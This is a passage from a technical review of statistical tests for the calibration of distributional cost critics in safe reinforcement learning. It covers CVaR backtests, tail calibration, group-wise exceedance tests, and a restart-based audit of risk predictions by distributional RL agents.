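They left out the size test in the first two rows because it assumes that the quantile is right. They recommend using either the size test with a count, or Z alone. They also recommend the third test as a supplement for detecting a wrong tail shape. The second and third rows and the calculation for the worked case are evidence against using Z alone.

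### Scoring CVaR

Squared error is lowest on average when the forecast is the true mean, and the quantile loss is lowest on average when the forecast is the true quantile. No score has this property for CVaR. For example, suppose one policy always costs 30, and another costs 60 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing otherwise. At tail share 0.05, both have a CVaR of 30, so a valid score would have its lowest average at 30 for both. If each episode uses one of the two policies, chosen with equal probability, the expected score is the average of the two policies' expected scores, so its minimum would also be at 30. But the worst 5% of these episodes consists of 1.25% that cost 60 and 3.75% that cost 30, so the CVaR is 37.5.

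Acerbi and Szekely argue that CVaR forecasts can be tested, although some people in finance had concluded that they could not be because CVaR has no score of its own. They reply that scores are for choosing between models, while a test of correctness needs only a statistic whose distribution is known when the forecast is right. Variance also has no score of its own, and statisticians test it routinely.

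Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree that tests of correctness don't need a score. They explain how to compare forecasts using earlier work by Fissler and Ziegel, which found scores for the quantile and CVaR together. A simple score of this type, for positive costs, is

S = (1/c) × [v + max(0, y − v)/ε] + ln c

where c is the predicted CVaR. The average of the bracket is R, which is lowest at the true quantile. With R fixed, R/c + ln c is lowest at c = R, so the best pair is the true quantile and the true CVaR.

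In the worked case, the critic's average score is 37.32/30 + ln 30 = 4.645. A rival critic that predicts the same quantile but a CVaR of 36 scores 4.620, which is better because lower scores are better. The engineer can't tell from either score alone whether a critic is right. To check whether the difference is more than chance, the engineer divides the average difference in score by its standard error, as in a paired test.

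Comparing scores can identify a critic that is calibrated but uninformative. Fissler and colleagues simulated outcomes whose mean changed from day to day. One forecaster knew the mean, and the other always predicted the overall distribution. With 250 outcomes, the uninformed forecaster passed the usual tests of correctness because its forecasts were calibrated. When the informed forecaster was the one under test, its joint score was significantly better in 87% of samples.

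### Tests that need only the predicted CVaR

Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, object that most CVaR tests also use a predicted quantile or the whole predicted tail. A rejection may then be due to those extra inputs and not to the CVaR. Their alternative is a regression in which the CVaR of the outcome depends on the prediction c:

CVaR of the cost = a + b × c

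A correct predictor has a = 0 and b = 1. One that is always 6.7 too low has a = 6.7 and b = 1, and one that predicts half the true CVaR has a = 0 and b = 2. CVaR can't be scored on its own, so the method adds a second regression for the quantile and fits both with a joint score.

Dimitriadis and Bayer offer three versions of the test. The auxiliary version uses predicted quantiles in the quantile regression. The strict version uses the predicted CVaR in both regressions, so it needs no other predictions. The intercept version fixes b at 1 and tests only a, which allows a one-sided test for underestimates.

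The predictions don't vary in the worked case, so the slope b can't be estimated and only the intercept version is suitable. It reduces to comparing the CVaR of the 1,000 costs, 36.7, with 30. The estimate of a is 6.7, with a standard error of about 2.

In simulations of financial returns, all three versions had false-alarm rates close to the intended level, and they were more powerful than two older tests in almost all settings. The older tests sometimes completely failed to detect a forecast made for the wrong quantile level.

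The strict and intercept versions assume that the quantile is a linear function of the predicted CVaR, which holds when the predicted distributions differ only in scale. Violating this assumption made little difference in the simulations, but the simulated outcomes were continuous, and the theory does not cover costs that are mostly zero or capped. The method also needs a fair number of exceedances, since 1,000 episodes at tail share 0.05 leave only about 50 tail costs for fitting a line.

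Moldenhauer and Pitera (2018), in another paper called *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, suggest a simpler test that also needs only the predicted CVaR. The engineer subtracts the prediction from each cost, sorts the differences from largest to smallest, and finds how many of the largest can be added before the total stops being positive. If the critic is right, this number is about 5% of the episodes. In the worked case, the 74 largest differences add up to 222, and each further episode lowers the total by between 6 and 30. The number is therefore between 81 and 110, so the critic's prediction of 30 is really the average of the worst 8% to 11% of episodes. The test's critical value, like that of Z, depends on the sample size.

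### Spectral tests

Unlike Dimitriadis and Bayer, Gordy and McNeil test the predicted tail distribution rather than the risk figure calculated from it. They argue that an accurate tail matters even more when that figure is CVaR, which depends on the whole tail. Their spectral tests need one PIT value per episode. The engineer chooses a range of quantile levels and a weight for each, and an episode's score is the total weight of the levels at or below its PIT value. The test compares the average score with the average expected if the PIT values were uniform.

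In the worked case, with equal weights on the levels 0.95 and 0.982, an episode scores 1 if its cost is between 24 and 30, and 2 if its cost is higher. 74 episodes cost more than 24, and 32 of those cost more than 30, so the total score is 74 + 32 = 106. If the critic were correct, the total would average 68.4 with a standard error of 10.0, so 106 is about 3.8 standard errors too high.

A test with one set of weights can miss errors that cancel within the range. If costs pass the lower levels too rarely and the higher ones too often, the average score may be close to its expected value. Adding a second set of weights usually catches these errors, because they are unlikely to cancel under both sets. In most of Gordy and McNeil's simulations, the most powerful version was the one that checks whether the PIT values, converted to a normal scale, are shifted or stretched within the range.

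The table shows the percentage of samples in which each test rejected a normal forecast. The heavy-tailed distributions have the same variance as the forecast. The count test uses the 0.99 quantile, and the spectral tests cover levels from 0.95 to 0.995. All tests are two-sided at the 5% level.

| True distribution | Outcomes | Count | Even weights | Shift and stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (forecast correct) | 250 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
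| | 750 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 250 | 17.4 | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| | 750 | 33.9 | 6.4 | 57.5 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 250 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 42.7 |
| | 750 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 93.1 |

Even with 750 outcomes, the test with even weights rejects a forecast with the milder of the two errors barely more often than a correct one. This matters because some published tests of expected shortfall also weight the tail evenly, though their range extends to level 1.

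Gordy and McNeil also extend the tests to outcomes that depend on earlier ones, as outcomes in a deployment log may. The extended versions check whether extreme PIT values tend to follow one another. In a simulation of 750 outcomes where the overall distribution was right but risk had persistent swings, extending the shift-and-stretch test raised its rejection rate from 15% to as much as 54%. Some extended versions had false-alarm rates above 10%, so the engineer should use simulation to check the false-alarm rate of the chosen version.

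Spectral tests use only PIT values, so they lose information about how large the most extreme costs are. In the worked case, if the range ends at level 0.995, every cost above 37.8 gets the same score, whether it is 40 or 4,000. Extending the range and giving the highest levels more weight helps, but Gordy and McNeil warn that one or two episodes can then determine the result.

### Tail calibration

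The tests so far start from a quantile level. Allen and colleagues instead start from a high threshold t on the outcome itself and split the forecast's task into two parts. The first is how often outcomes pass t, which they measure by the occurrence ratio:

(number of outcomes above t)/(sum of the predicted probabilities of exceeding t)

The other is how far outcomes go beyond t. For each outcome y above the threshold, with F the predicted distribution function, the excess PIT is

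(F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t))

The excess PIT value is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than y, given that the outcome exceeds t. A forecast is tail calibrated if, as t rises toward the largest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the excess PIT values become uniform between 0 and 1.

In the worked case, the occurrence ratio is 74/50 = 1.48 at a threshold of 24 and 32/18.4 = 1.74 at 30, so the critic's relative error in frequency is larger at the higher threshold. The second ratio has a one-sided binomial p-value of about 0.002. With t = 24, a cost y has an excess PIT of 1 − e^(−(y − 24)/6), which is 0.63 for a cost of 30 and 0.78 for a cost of 33.

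Neither condition is enough alone. If a critic predicts half the true probability of every cost above 24, the excess PIT values are still uniform, because the factor of one half cancels, but the occurrence ratio is 2. Allen and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a "misinformed forecaster". Each outcome is exponentially distributed with a scale that varies from case to case, and the forecaster draws its own scale independently from the same distribution as the true scale. Its predicted exceedance probabilities are right on average at every threshold. But very large outcomes occur mostly when the true scale is large, and the forecast scale is then usually too small, so the excess PIT values cluster near 1.

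Allen and colleagues prove that if the forecast never changes, as with the single start state in the worked case, an occurrence ratio that approaches 1 as the threshold rises is enough to establish tail calibration. A ratio of 1 at a single finite threshold doesn't establish it, because the right number of costs can exceed 24 while too many exceed 30.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration either. In a simple version of one of their examples, costs are spread evenly between 10 and 20. A critic predicts an even spread either from 0 to 20 or from 10 to 30, chosen at random with equal probability. The PIT values fall evenly between 0.5 and 1 for the first prediction and between 0 and 0.5 for the second, so overall they are exactly uniform. But the predicted probability of a cost above 19 is 5% in the first case and 55% in the second, an average of 30%. The true probability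 is 10%, so the occurrence ratio at 19 is one-third.

### The rainfall study

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, 81,548 forecasts in all. They compared four methods:

- the raw output of a weather model run 51 times
- a smooth logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as those runs
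- a logistic distribution whose parameters were fitted to past forecasts and observations
- a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail, fitted in the same way

The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall. For each one, a binomial test was used for the occurrence ratio and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the excess PIT. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the observed distribution of the excess PIT values and a uniform one.

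At 10 and 15 mm, the first three methods had p-values of essentially zero on both tests. The extreme value forecasts did much better:

| Threshold | Occurrence (binomial) | Excess PIT (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues conclude that these forecasts are tail calibrated, although three of the six p-values are below 0.05. With this much data, even small errors become statistically significant. The tests also assume that the forecasts are independent, but the same storm often affects nearby stations, so the p-values are probably too small.

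An ordinary accuracy score would have led to the wrong choice. The fitted logistic forecasts had much too light tails, yet they scored about 1% better than the extreme value forecasts on the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss errors that matter for cost critics. With 74 exceedances, it rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the observed and predicted distributions is at least about 0.16. In the worked case, the gap at a cost of 30 is only 0.06, since 57% of the exceedances are at or below 30 compared with 63% predicted. A few enormous costs hardly change the largest gap, because their excess PIT values are all close to 1, but they can greatly change CVaR. A test of the mean excess is better suited to a penalty based on CVaR.

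### Rare disasters and scoring rules

The rainfall result illustrates the limit on proper scoring rules mentioned in the first section. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues add that combining scoring rules doesn't help, and that rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same limitation.

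Suppose one episode in 10,000 ends in a disaster that has a cost of 100,000, and all the others follow the critic's distribution from the worked case. The critic still predicts a CVaR of 30, but the true CVaR is about 230, because the disasters add 0.0001 × 100,000/0.05 = 200. The critic's expected continuous ranked probability score is worse than the true distribution's by the integral of the squared difference between the two distribution functions, which is about 0.0001² × 100,000 = 0.001. That difference is far too small to notice among ordinary variations in cost.

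The tests in this section can't detect such an error without data either. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of general-purpose prediction models for data in tables, makes the related point that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when suitable scores exist. Tail calibration therefore has to be checked at thresholds that enough episodes exceed, and a pass gives no information about costs far beyond the highest threshold.

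### Costs with a maximum

Many safety costs have a cap, for example because an episode ends after a certain amount of damage. Allen and colleagues prove that a continuous forecast can't meet the severity condition if the outcome has a positive probability of equaling its maximum.

Suppose an episode ends when its cost reaches 60, and 2% of episodes get that far. A critic gives the right probability to costs up to 50 but spreads the remaining 2% evenly between 50 and 60. The occurrence ratio is 1 at a threshold of 50, 10 at 59, and 100 at 59.9. It grows without bound as the threshold approaches 60, so the limiting definition makes the error look unbounded, even though the critic underestimates CVaR by only 0.02 × 5/0.05 = 2.

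The engineer should therefore choose a few thresholds well below the cap and test the share of episodes at the cap separately. A binomial test can compare that share with the critic's predicted probability of reaching the cap. For a quantile critic, that probability is the share of quantile levels at which the predicted quantile, rounded to a possible cost, equals the cap. For the excess PIT, the critic's distribution must have the same probability at the cap, and the engineer must randomise the values of capped episodes as in the earlier PIT formula.

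If more than 5% of episodes reach the cap, the 95% quantile and the CVaR both equal the cap, and no cost can exceed the quantile. The only thing left to test in the tail is then the share of episodes that reach the cap. Caps can also differ between start states, which the definition of tail calibration doesn't cover. In that case, each group of start states with the same cap needs its own thresholds.

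The table matches each quantity with a test. Every test needs fresh episodes and their costs, so the third column lists only what the critic has to supply.

| Quantity | Test | Needed from the critic | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often costs exceed the quantile | Exact binomial test | Quantile | Size of the excess |
| Average size of exceedances | Size test of Acerbi and Szekely | Quantile, CVaR and tail distribution | Number of exceedances |
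| Frequency times size | Z, with a simulated p-value | Quantile, CVaR and tail distribution | Opposite errors that cancel; size errors when the excess is small compared with the quantile |
| CVaR, with little dependence on the quantile | R, with a simulated p-value | Quantile, CVaR and tail distribution | Whether frequency or size is wrong |
| CVaR alone | Regression of Dimitriadis and Bayer | CVaR, varying between episodes unless only the intercept is tested | Errors in tail shape that leave CVaR unchanged |
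| Probabilities across a range of tail levels | Spectral test of Gordy and McNeil | One PIT value per episode | Size of costs beyond the range; cancelling errors if there is only one set of weights |
| Frequency and severity above a fixed cost | Occurrence ratio and excess PIT | Distribution above the threshold | Costs beyond the highest threshold with enough data |
| Share of episodes at the cap | Binomial test | Probability of reaching the cap | Costs below the cap |
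| Which of two critics is better | Joint score of quantile and CVaR | Quantile and CVaR from both | Whether either critic is right |

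## Testing predictions for particular states and actions

An exceedance rate of exactly 5% can hide a dangerous error. Suppose 1,000 fresh episodes start from many different states, and the engineer compares each cost with the 95% quantile that the critic predicted for that start. In 800 episodes the robot starts in an empty room, and 8 costs (1%) exceed the prediction. In the other 200 it starts near people, and 42 (21%) do. The total is 50, or 5% of all episodes, so Kupiec's statistic is zero and the critic passes, even though its predictions are too low for starts near people.

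If the tails have the exponential shape of the worked case, with mean excess 6, the predicted CVaR is 6 ln(0.21/0.05) = 8.6 too low near people and 6 ln(0.05/0.01) = 9.7 too high in the empty room. Its average over all starts is 6.0 too high. A multiplier that depends on this average, like the one in WCSAC, would be larger than necessary overall, even though the critic underestimates the cost near people.

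### Why policies seek out underestimated costs

Training can make such an error worse. Suppose the robot can go through the empty room or the crowded one, and the policy picks the crowded route in 20% of episodes. The critic understates the difference in CVaR between the routes by about 18, so the crowded route looks much safer than it is. If that route also earns more reward, policy updates will send the robot there more often. Once it goes there in half of all episodes, the overall exceedance rate is 11%. The critic hasn't changed, but its earlier pass was valid only for the earlier mix of states.

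Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the result of this selection in SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm. During training on two example tasks, they compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 episodes under the current policy. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' measurements on two other algorithms. However, both studies tested predicted means, and neither reported the error separately for different kinds of state.

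When the policy visits a state whose cost the critic underestimates, it collects data that can correct the estimate. An overestimate can last longer, because the policy avoids the state. Underestimates of the upper tail of the cost distribution are slow to correct, since most visits to a dangerous state end without a high cost.

### Exceedance rates by group

The simplest remedy is to run the binomial test within groups. In the example, a correct critic would average 10 exceedances in the 200 high-risk episodes, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the observed 42 is more than ten standard deviations above that average.

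Predicted risk is a good first grouping because it needs no knowledge of the task and matches how a policy selects actions. The engineer sorts the episodes by their predicted quantile and divides them into, say, five groups of 200. Counts of 21, 12, 8, 5 and 4, from the lowest predictions to the highest, also add up to 50, but the critic is then too optimistic where it predicts the least risk. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) applied a similar check to networks that predict from camera images whether a simulated vehicle or a balancing pole will stay safe. Before recalibration, the networks were often overconfident about the outcome they rated more likely.

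It is also useful to group predictions by region of the state space, such as by distance to the nearest obstacle, or by type of action. The engineer has to define these groups using only information available when the critic made its prediction. Grouping episodes by whether they ended in a collision would make even a perfect critic appear to fail. Grouping by action is also limited because the fresh episodes contain only the actions the policy chose, so they can't show whether the critic's predictions were right for actions the policy didn't choose.

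### Controlling false discoveries

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 40 independent groups and a 5% test in each, a correct critic has up to an 87% chance of failing at least one test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but reduces power. With ten groups of 100 episodes each, the number of exceedances needed to fail a group's test rises from 10 to 12, and the chance of detecting a doubled exceedance rate in a given group falls from 55% to 30%.

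The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. To limit that share to 10% across 40 groups, the engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.10 × k/40. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.0085 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.10. The thresholds for those four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010. The third p-value is above its threshold, but the fourth is below its threshold, so the procedure flags all four groups. Bonferroni at 5% would flag only one. In a safety test, missing a bad group usually does more harm than a false alarm, which the engineer can resolve by running more episodes from that group.

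Searching for the worst region makes the problem harder, because there are so many possible regions. Even if a critic is perfect, the worst of 100 separate groups of 100 episodes will typically contain about 11 exceedances, more than twice the expected 5. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that a common method, scanning slices of the input space for the one with the worst coverage, overstates errors when test data are scarce. One way to avoid this is to search for the worst region in half of the episodes and test that region on the other half. The paper itself recommends training a classifier to estimate how coverage varies with the inputs. For a cost critic, the classifier would predict exceedances from the state. If its predictions on held-out episodes were more accurate than a constant prediction of 5%, that would reveal an error in the critic.

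### The dynamic quantile test

A regression can check many features at once without dividing the episodes into groups. *CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 2004) introduced the dynamic quantile test for forecasts of financial losses. For a cost critic that predicts the 0.95 quantile, each episode gets a value h, which is 0.95 if the cost exceeds the prediction and −0.05 otherwise. If the predicted quantile is right, h averages zero given anything known at the time of the prediction, so nothing known then should help predict h.

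The engineer puts this information in a table X, with one row for each episode and one column for each feature, including a column of ones for the overall rate. The test statistic is

DQ = h′X(X′X)⁻¹X′h/(0.05 × 0.95)

For a correct critic and a large sample, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as X has columns. (The formula printed in *CAViaR* for new data also divides by the number of outcomes, apparently by mistake, and would almost never reject. *Quantile Convolutional Neural Networks for Value at Risk Forecasting* (2019) gives the version above.)

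In the example, X can have a column of ones and a column that marks high-risk starts. The statistic then reduces to a sum over the two groups of

(observed − expected)²/(episodes × 0.05 × 0.95)

which is 32²/38 + 32²/9.5 = 26.9 + 107.8 = 134.7. The 5% critical value is 5.99, so the test rejects a critic that passed the overall count perfectly.

Engle and Manganelli use an extreme forecaster to show why the features should include the predicted quantile itself. In a version adapted to costs, the forecaster ignores the state and predicts a 95% quantile of one million with probability 0.95 and of −1 with probability 0.05. Costs exceed its predictions 5% of the time, and the exceedances are independent, so it passes both the binomial test and Christoffersen's Markov test. But anyone who sees the prediction knows whether the cost will exceed it, and a regression of the exceedances on the prediction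 detects this.

In a less artificial case from their results on real data, an adaptive forecast of the 99% loss quantile for the S&P 500 had 6 exceedances in 500 days, when 5 were expected, yet the dynamic quantile test rejected it (p = 0.0035). *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports a 99% forecast over 572 days that also failed this test (p = 0.017) but passed Christoffersen's joint test (p = 0.137). The chi-squared approximation is unreliable with only five or six expected exceedances, so these p-values are weak evidence that the dynamic quantile test is more sensitive. An engineer with few expected exceedances should simulate the p-value by replacing the observed exceedances with random ones, each with probability 0.05, and recalculating the statistic several thousand times.

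The financial versions usually include the previous four exceedances as features. These are useless when episodes are drawn independently, so features such as speed, distance to obstacles and type of action should replace them. A straight-line regression on speed will miss a critic that errs in the same direction at low and high speeds but not in between. Squared terms or indicators for speed bands can help detect this pattern, though each added feature makes the test less sensitive to any one error.

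The test counts exceedances, so it ignores their size. Gordy and McNeil treat it as a special case of their own regressions, which can use PIT values from a whole range of tail levels. For a penalty based on CVaR, the engineer can also use the R statistic from the previous section and regress

v + max(0, y − v)/0.05 − c

on the same features, where v is the predicted quantile, y the cost and c the predicted CVaR. If v and c are both right, this averages zero in every state. It varies far more between episodes than h does, so it needs larger samples.

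### Why no test covers every state

All these methods average over some set of states. If the states are continuous, the same state never occurs twice, so checking each state separately requires restarts or further assumptions.

If each state appears only once, an engineer cannot tell whether a critic that predicts a 95% quantile of 24 everywhere is right at every state or wrong at every state. The critic is right if every state leads to a cost above 24 with probability 0.05. It is wrong at every state if the state completely determines the outcome, so that 5% of states, scattered too finely for any pattern to show, always lead to a cost above 24 and the rest never do. In both cases, the engineer sees costs above 24 in about 5% of episodes, with no visible pattern.

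Statisticians have proved related limits for prediction intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that a method that guarantees the intended coverage at every point, for any distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version of the theorem that also applies to bounded outcomes. If a cost has a maximum, an upper bound with 95% coverage guaranteed at every state would have to equal that maximum at least 95% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for means and medians, so the problem also affects critics that predict only a mean.

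An engineer can avoid the impossibility by assuming that similar states have similar cost distributions, which rules out the finely scattered world. That assumption is least likely to hold near sharp boundaries, such as the speed above which a robot can no longer stop in time. If a simulator can save its full state and restart from it with new random events, the engineer doesn't need the assumption for the states tested this way, because running one state many times is enough to tell the two imaginary worlds apart.

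### An audit with restarts

In the July preprint *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) used restarts to test distributional predictions of total reward, not cost, state by state. Three kinds of agent made these predictions by learning a reward distribution for each action: QR-DQN predicts a fixed set of quantiles, C51 assigns probabilities to fixed reward values, and IQN takes the quantile level as an input. Prasad trained them in 33 runs on MinAtar's small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix.

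The audit asks whether the predicted differences in risk between actions are real. It takes the two actions with the highest predicted means and calculates

gap = average |difference between quantiles at the same level| − |difference between means|

The average absolute difference between quantiles is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The gap between this distance and the absolute difference in means is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile level. If the gap is positive, each action is better at some levels, so a choice based on risk can differ from one based on the mean. In the maze from the first section, the short path costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1, and the long path always costs 25. The distance is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 85 = 22 and the means differ by 5, so the gap is 22 − 5 = 17. If the long path always cost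 120, the short one would be better at every level and the gap would be zero.

For each training run, the audit followed these steps:

1. Run the agent, collect 2,000 different states and rank them by predicted gap.
2. Draw seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking, from the top 0.5% to the bottom half, which gives 49 states.
3. Restart the simulator from saved copies of each state, force one of the two actions, then follow the agent's usual policy. Do this 2,000 times for each action.
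4. Calculate the gap between the observed rewards and compare it with the predicted gap.

Several simulator states can look identical to the agent, so Prasad saved simulator copies from up to 16 visits to each audited state. If those copies led to different average rewards, some predicted spread would be justified, so he also reported separate results for the states where the averages did not differ.

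A permutation test confirms that a trade-off exists if the observed gap is larger than the gaps between random halves of the rewards from a single action, which can differ only by chance. A bootstrap test refutes the predicted gap if it is above the 97.5th percentile of the gaps calculated from resampled rewards. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limited false discoveries to 10%. If a trade-off is real but the predicted gap exaggerates it, the tests could in principle confirm the trade-off and refute the predicted gap. If the trade-off is small, they may do neither.

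### Mostly false trade-offs

The table shows the percentage of predicted gaps in the top 2% of each agent's ranking that the audit refuted, with the percentage for the rest of the ranking in brackets.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84 (20) | 84 (15) | 66 (5) |
| C51 | 81 (10) | 95 (16) | 57 (5) |
| IQN | 64 (7) | 79 (7) | 40 (8) |

The audit confirmed none of the trade-offs predicted at the 1,617 states. In 14 of the 70 top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout, for example, the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave exactly the same reward, but the agents predicted gaps of up to 0.44.

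Large predicted gaps are easier to refute than small ones, which partly explains the contrast between the top of the ranking and the rest. To allow for this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN run's predicted gaps among its states and repeated the test. Shuffling changed the average refutation rate at the top only from 79% to 81%, so the agents placed their largest gaps no better than chance. But when there are almost no real trade-offs to find, any ranking will do about as badly as a shuffled one. The result shows that the agents predicted risks that weren't there, but it is little evidence of whether they would have found real ones in these games.

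Prasad therefore built a control environment with known risks. In a ten-step corridor, the agent chooses at each step between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus a visible amount on a coin toss. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and the four misses were states where the amount was zero, so there was no real trade-off. With smaller gambles, it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at each size. The correlation between predicted and observed gaps was 0.92 in the main version and roughly zero in the games.

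The control shows that the audit can detect real risk and that QR-DQN can learn it. But it is an easy case because the risk is visible, immediate and decided by an even coin toss. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes would occur only about twice in 2,000 restarts, so the control doesn't establish that the audit would confirm such a rare risk.

Poor training doesn't explain the false trade-offs, which were as common in Breakout after 500,000 steps as after three million, even though the score nearly doubled in between. The specific false trade-offs varied from one training run to the next. They also appeared in a pretrained agent for the full-size Breakout, where the audit refuted all 14 of the top predictions. That agent had trained without the random action repeats used in the audit, so Prasad doesn't count it as an independent replication.

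### Choosing the safer action by CVaR

A false gap matters only if it changes a decision. Prasad took the top-ranked states where the two actions had clearly different true CVaRs and checked how often the action with the higher predicted CVaR was the safer one. CVaR here is the mean of the worst 10% of rewards. The baseline was to pick the action with the higher predicted mean.

For QR-DQN in Breakout, the CVaR choice was right at 81% of 27 states and the mean choice at 44%. Compared with the better action, the CVaR choice lost an average of 0.20 in CVaR and the mean choice lost 1.36. In Seaquest the CVaR choice was right at 34% of 35 states and the mean choice at 63%, and the CVaR choice's average loss was about twice as large as the mean choice's. In Asterix both were near chance. C51 did worse with CVaR than with the mean in all three games, while IQN did better with CVaR in Breakout and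 worse in Asterix. Prasad found no signal that a user could check in advance to decide whether to trust the advice.

These numbers are small, and states from the same training run may share errors, so the Seaquest result (p = 0.045 against chance) is suggestive at best. The mean's 44% success rate in Breakout is odd, because where no real trade-off exists, the action with the higher true mean also has the better CVaR. This suggests that the predicted means were often in the wrong order as well.

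### Two ways a restart can mislead

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In one, the saved copies of the simulator included its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The true distribution therefore appeared to be a single value, and all predicted risk looked false. There was no error message, and he noticed only because a game with random events was behaving predictably. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

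This mistake could let a cost critic's dangerous prediction pass. If all 1,000 restarts from the start state of the worked case replayed one episode, there would be a 93% chance that its cost was 24 or less. In that case, the engineer would count no exceedances, and a one-sided test would pass the critic. Counting the distinct costs is a quick check, but it can miss the mistake if the policy also chooses actions at random, because the costs then vary even though the simulator's random events repeat.

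The other mistake came from the gap statistic, which is positive even when two sets of rewards come from the same distribution. Chance moves some quantiles up and others down, and taking absolute values prevents these differences from cancelling. The gap shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of restarts. For one Breakout state with 200 restarts, the gap from noise alone averaged 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, so two-thirds of the predictions appeared to be confirmed. The permutation test avoids the problem because its comparison gaps contain the same kind of noise.

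### What recalibration could not recover

Prasad also tested whether the predicted gaps were merely on the wrong scale. He fitted an increasing function from predicted to observed gaps on some of the states, then applied it to the others. In the control environment, the audit refuted none of the adjusted gaps, and they still identified 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In the games, the only adjustment that reduced refutations shrank the largest gaps to 12–22% of their size, and the adjusted gaps then identified none of the real trade-offs. These predictions passed because they showed almost no difference in risk, much like those of the critic in the first section that gave both paths through the maze the same distribution.

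Prasad concludes that the information was missing and that rescaling could not supply it. Shrinking the gaps toward zero was also roughly right for games with so few real trade-offs. Training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR didn't help, with 88–98% of the top predictions refuted. Averaging five networks lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 57% in Asterix but hardly helped in Seaquest.

One method he names as untested comes from *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, in which Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) calibrate a quantile agent's predictions during training on the same games. They aim for 90% coverage of the learning targets. These targets depend on the agent's own later predictions, so the coverage may not hold for the rewards that actually follow.

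### How far the audit applies to cost critics

The audit is a single-author preprint about rewards in small games, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Cost critics under a constraint could do worse, because costs are often sparse and training pushes the policy toward actions whose costs are underestimated. They could also do better if the dangers are as easy to recognize as the gambles in the corridor.

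The audit also tests only differences between actions, so a critic that predicts every cost 6.7 too low would pass. It is therefore more relevant to the policy update than to a multiplier like WCSAC's. Even for the policy update, it can miss an error that shifts one action's whole distribution, if the same action remains better at every level.

Comparable tests on cost critics are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared learned and true cost distributions in three tasks and found that one model underestimated the expected cost despite high accuracy, but it compared whole distributions rather than individual states. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured episode costs for five standard algorithms in three navigation tasks. The worst 10% of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. They also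 trained a policy with a critic that predicts 32 quantiles for each state and action. As they strengthened the penalty, reward collapsed while the tail of episode costs stayed far over the limit. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the task has to be done. False differences in predicted risk between actions could have the same effect. The study didn't compare the critic's predictions with observed costs, but restarts could separate the two explanations.

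An engineer could run that comparison by restarting the simulator at states where the choice between two actions depends on the critic's CVaR, and using R to estimate the true CVaR of each action. With 2,000 restarts per action and tails like the one the critic predicts in the worked case, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 1.2, which is small enough to detect an error of 3 in the predicted difference about 80% of the time. Testing 49 states this way takes 196,000 episodes. Prasad's whole audit used 9.6 million episodes and less than $9 of computing time, but his games take far less computation to simulate than most robots.

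## Testing repeatedly while the policy changes

A calibration test applies to one policy and one critic, and training soon replaces both. Even if the critic stays the same, a policy update can change which states the policy visits and what costs follow, as with the crowded route in the previous section. Marx and Kuleshov describe the same feedback in other fields, where decisions based on a forecast change the data to be predicted next.

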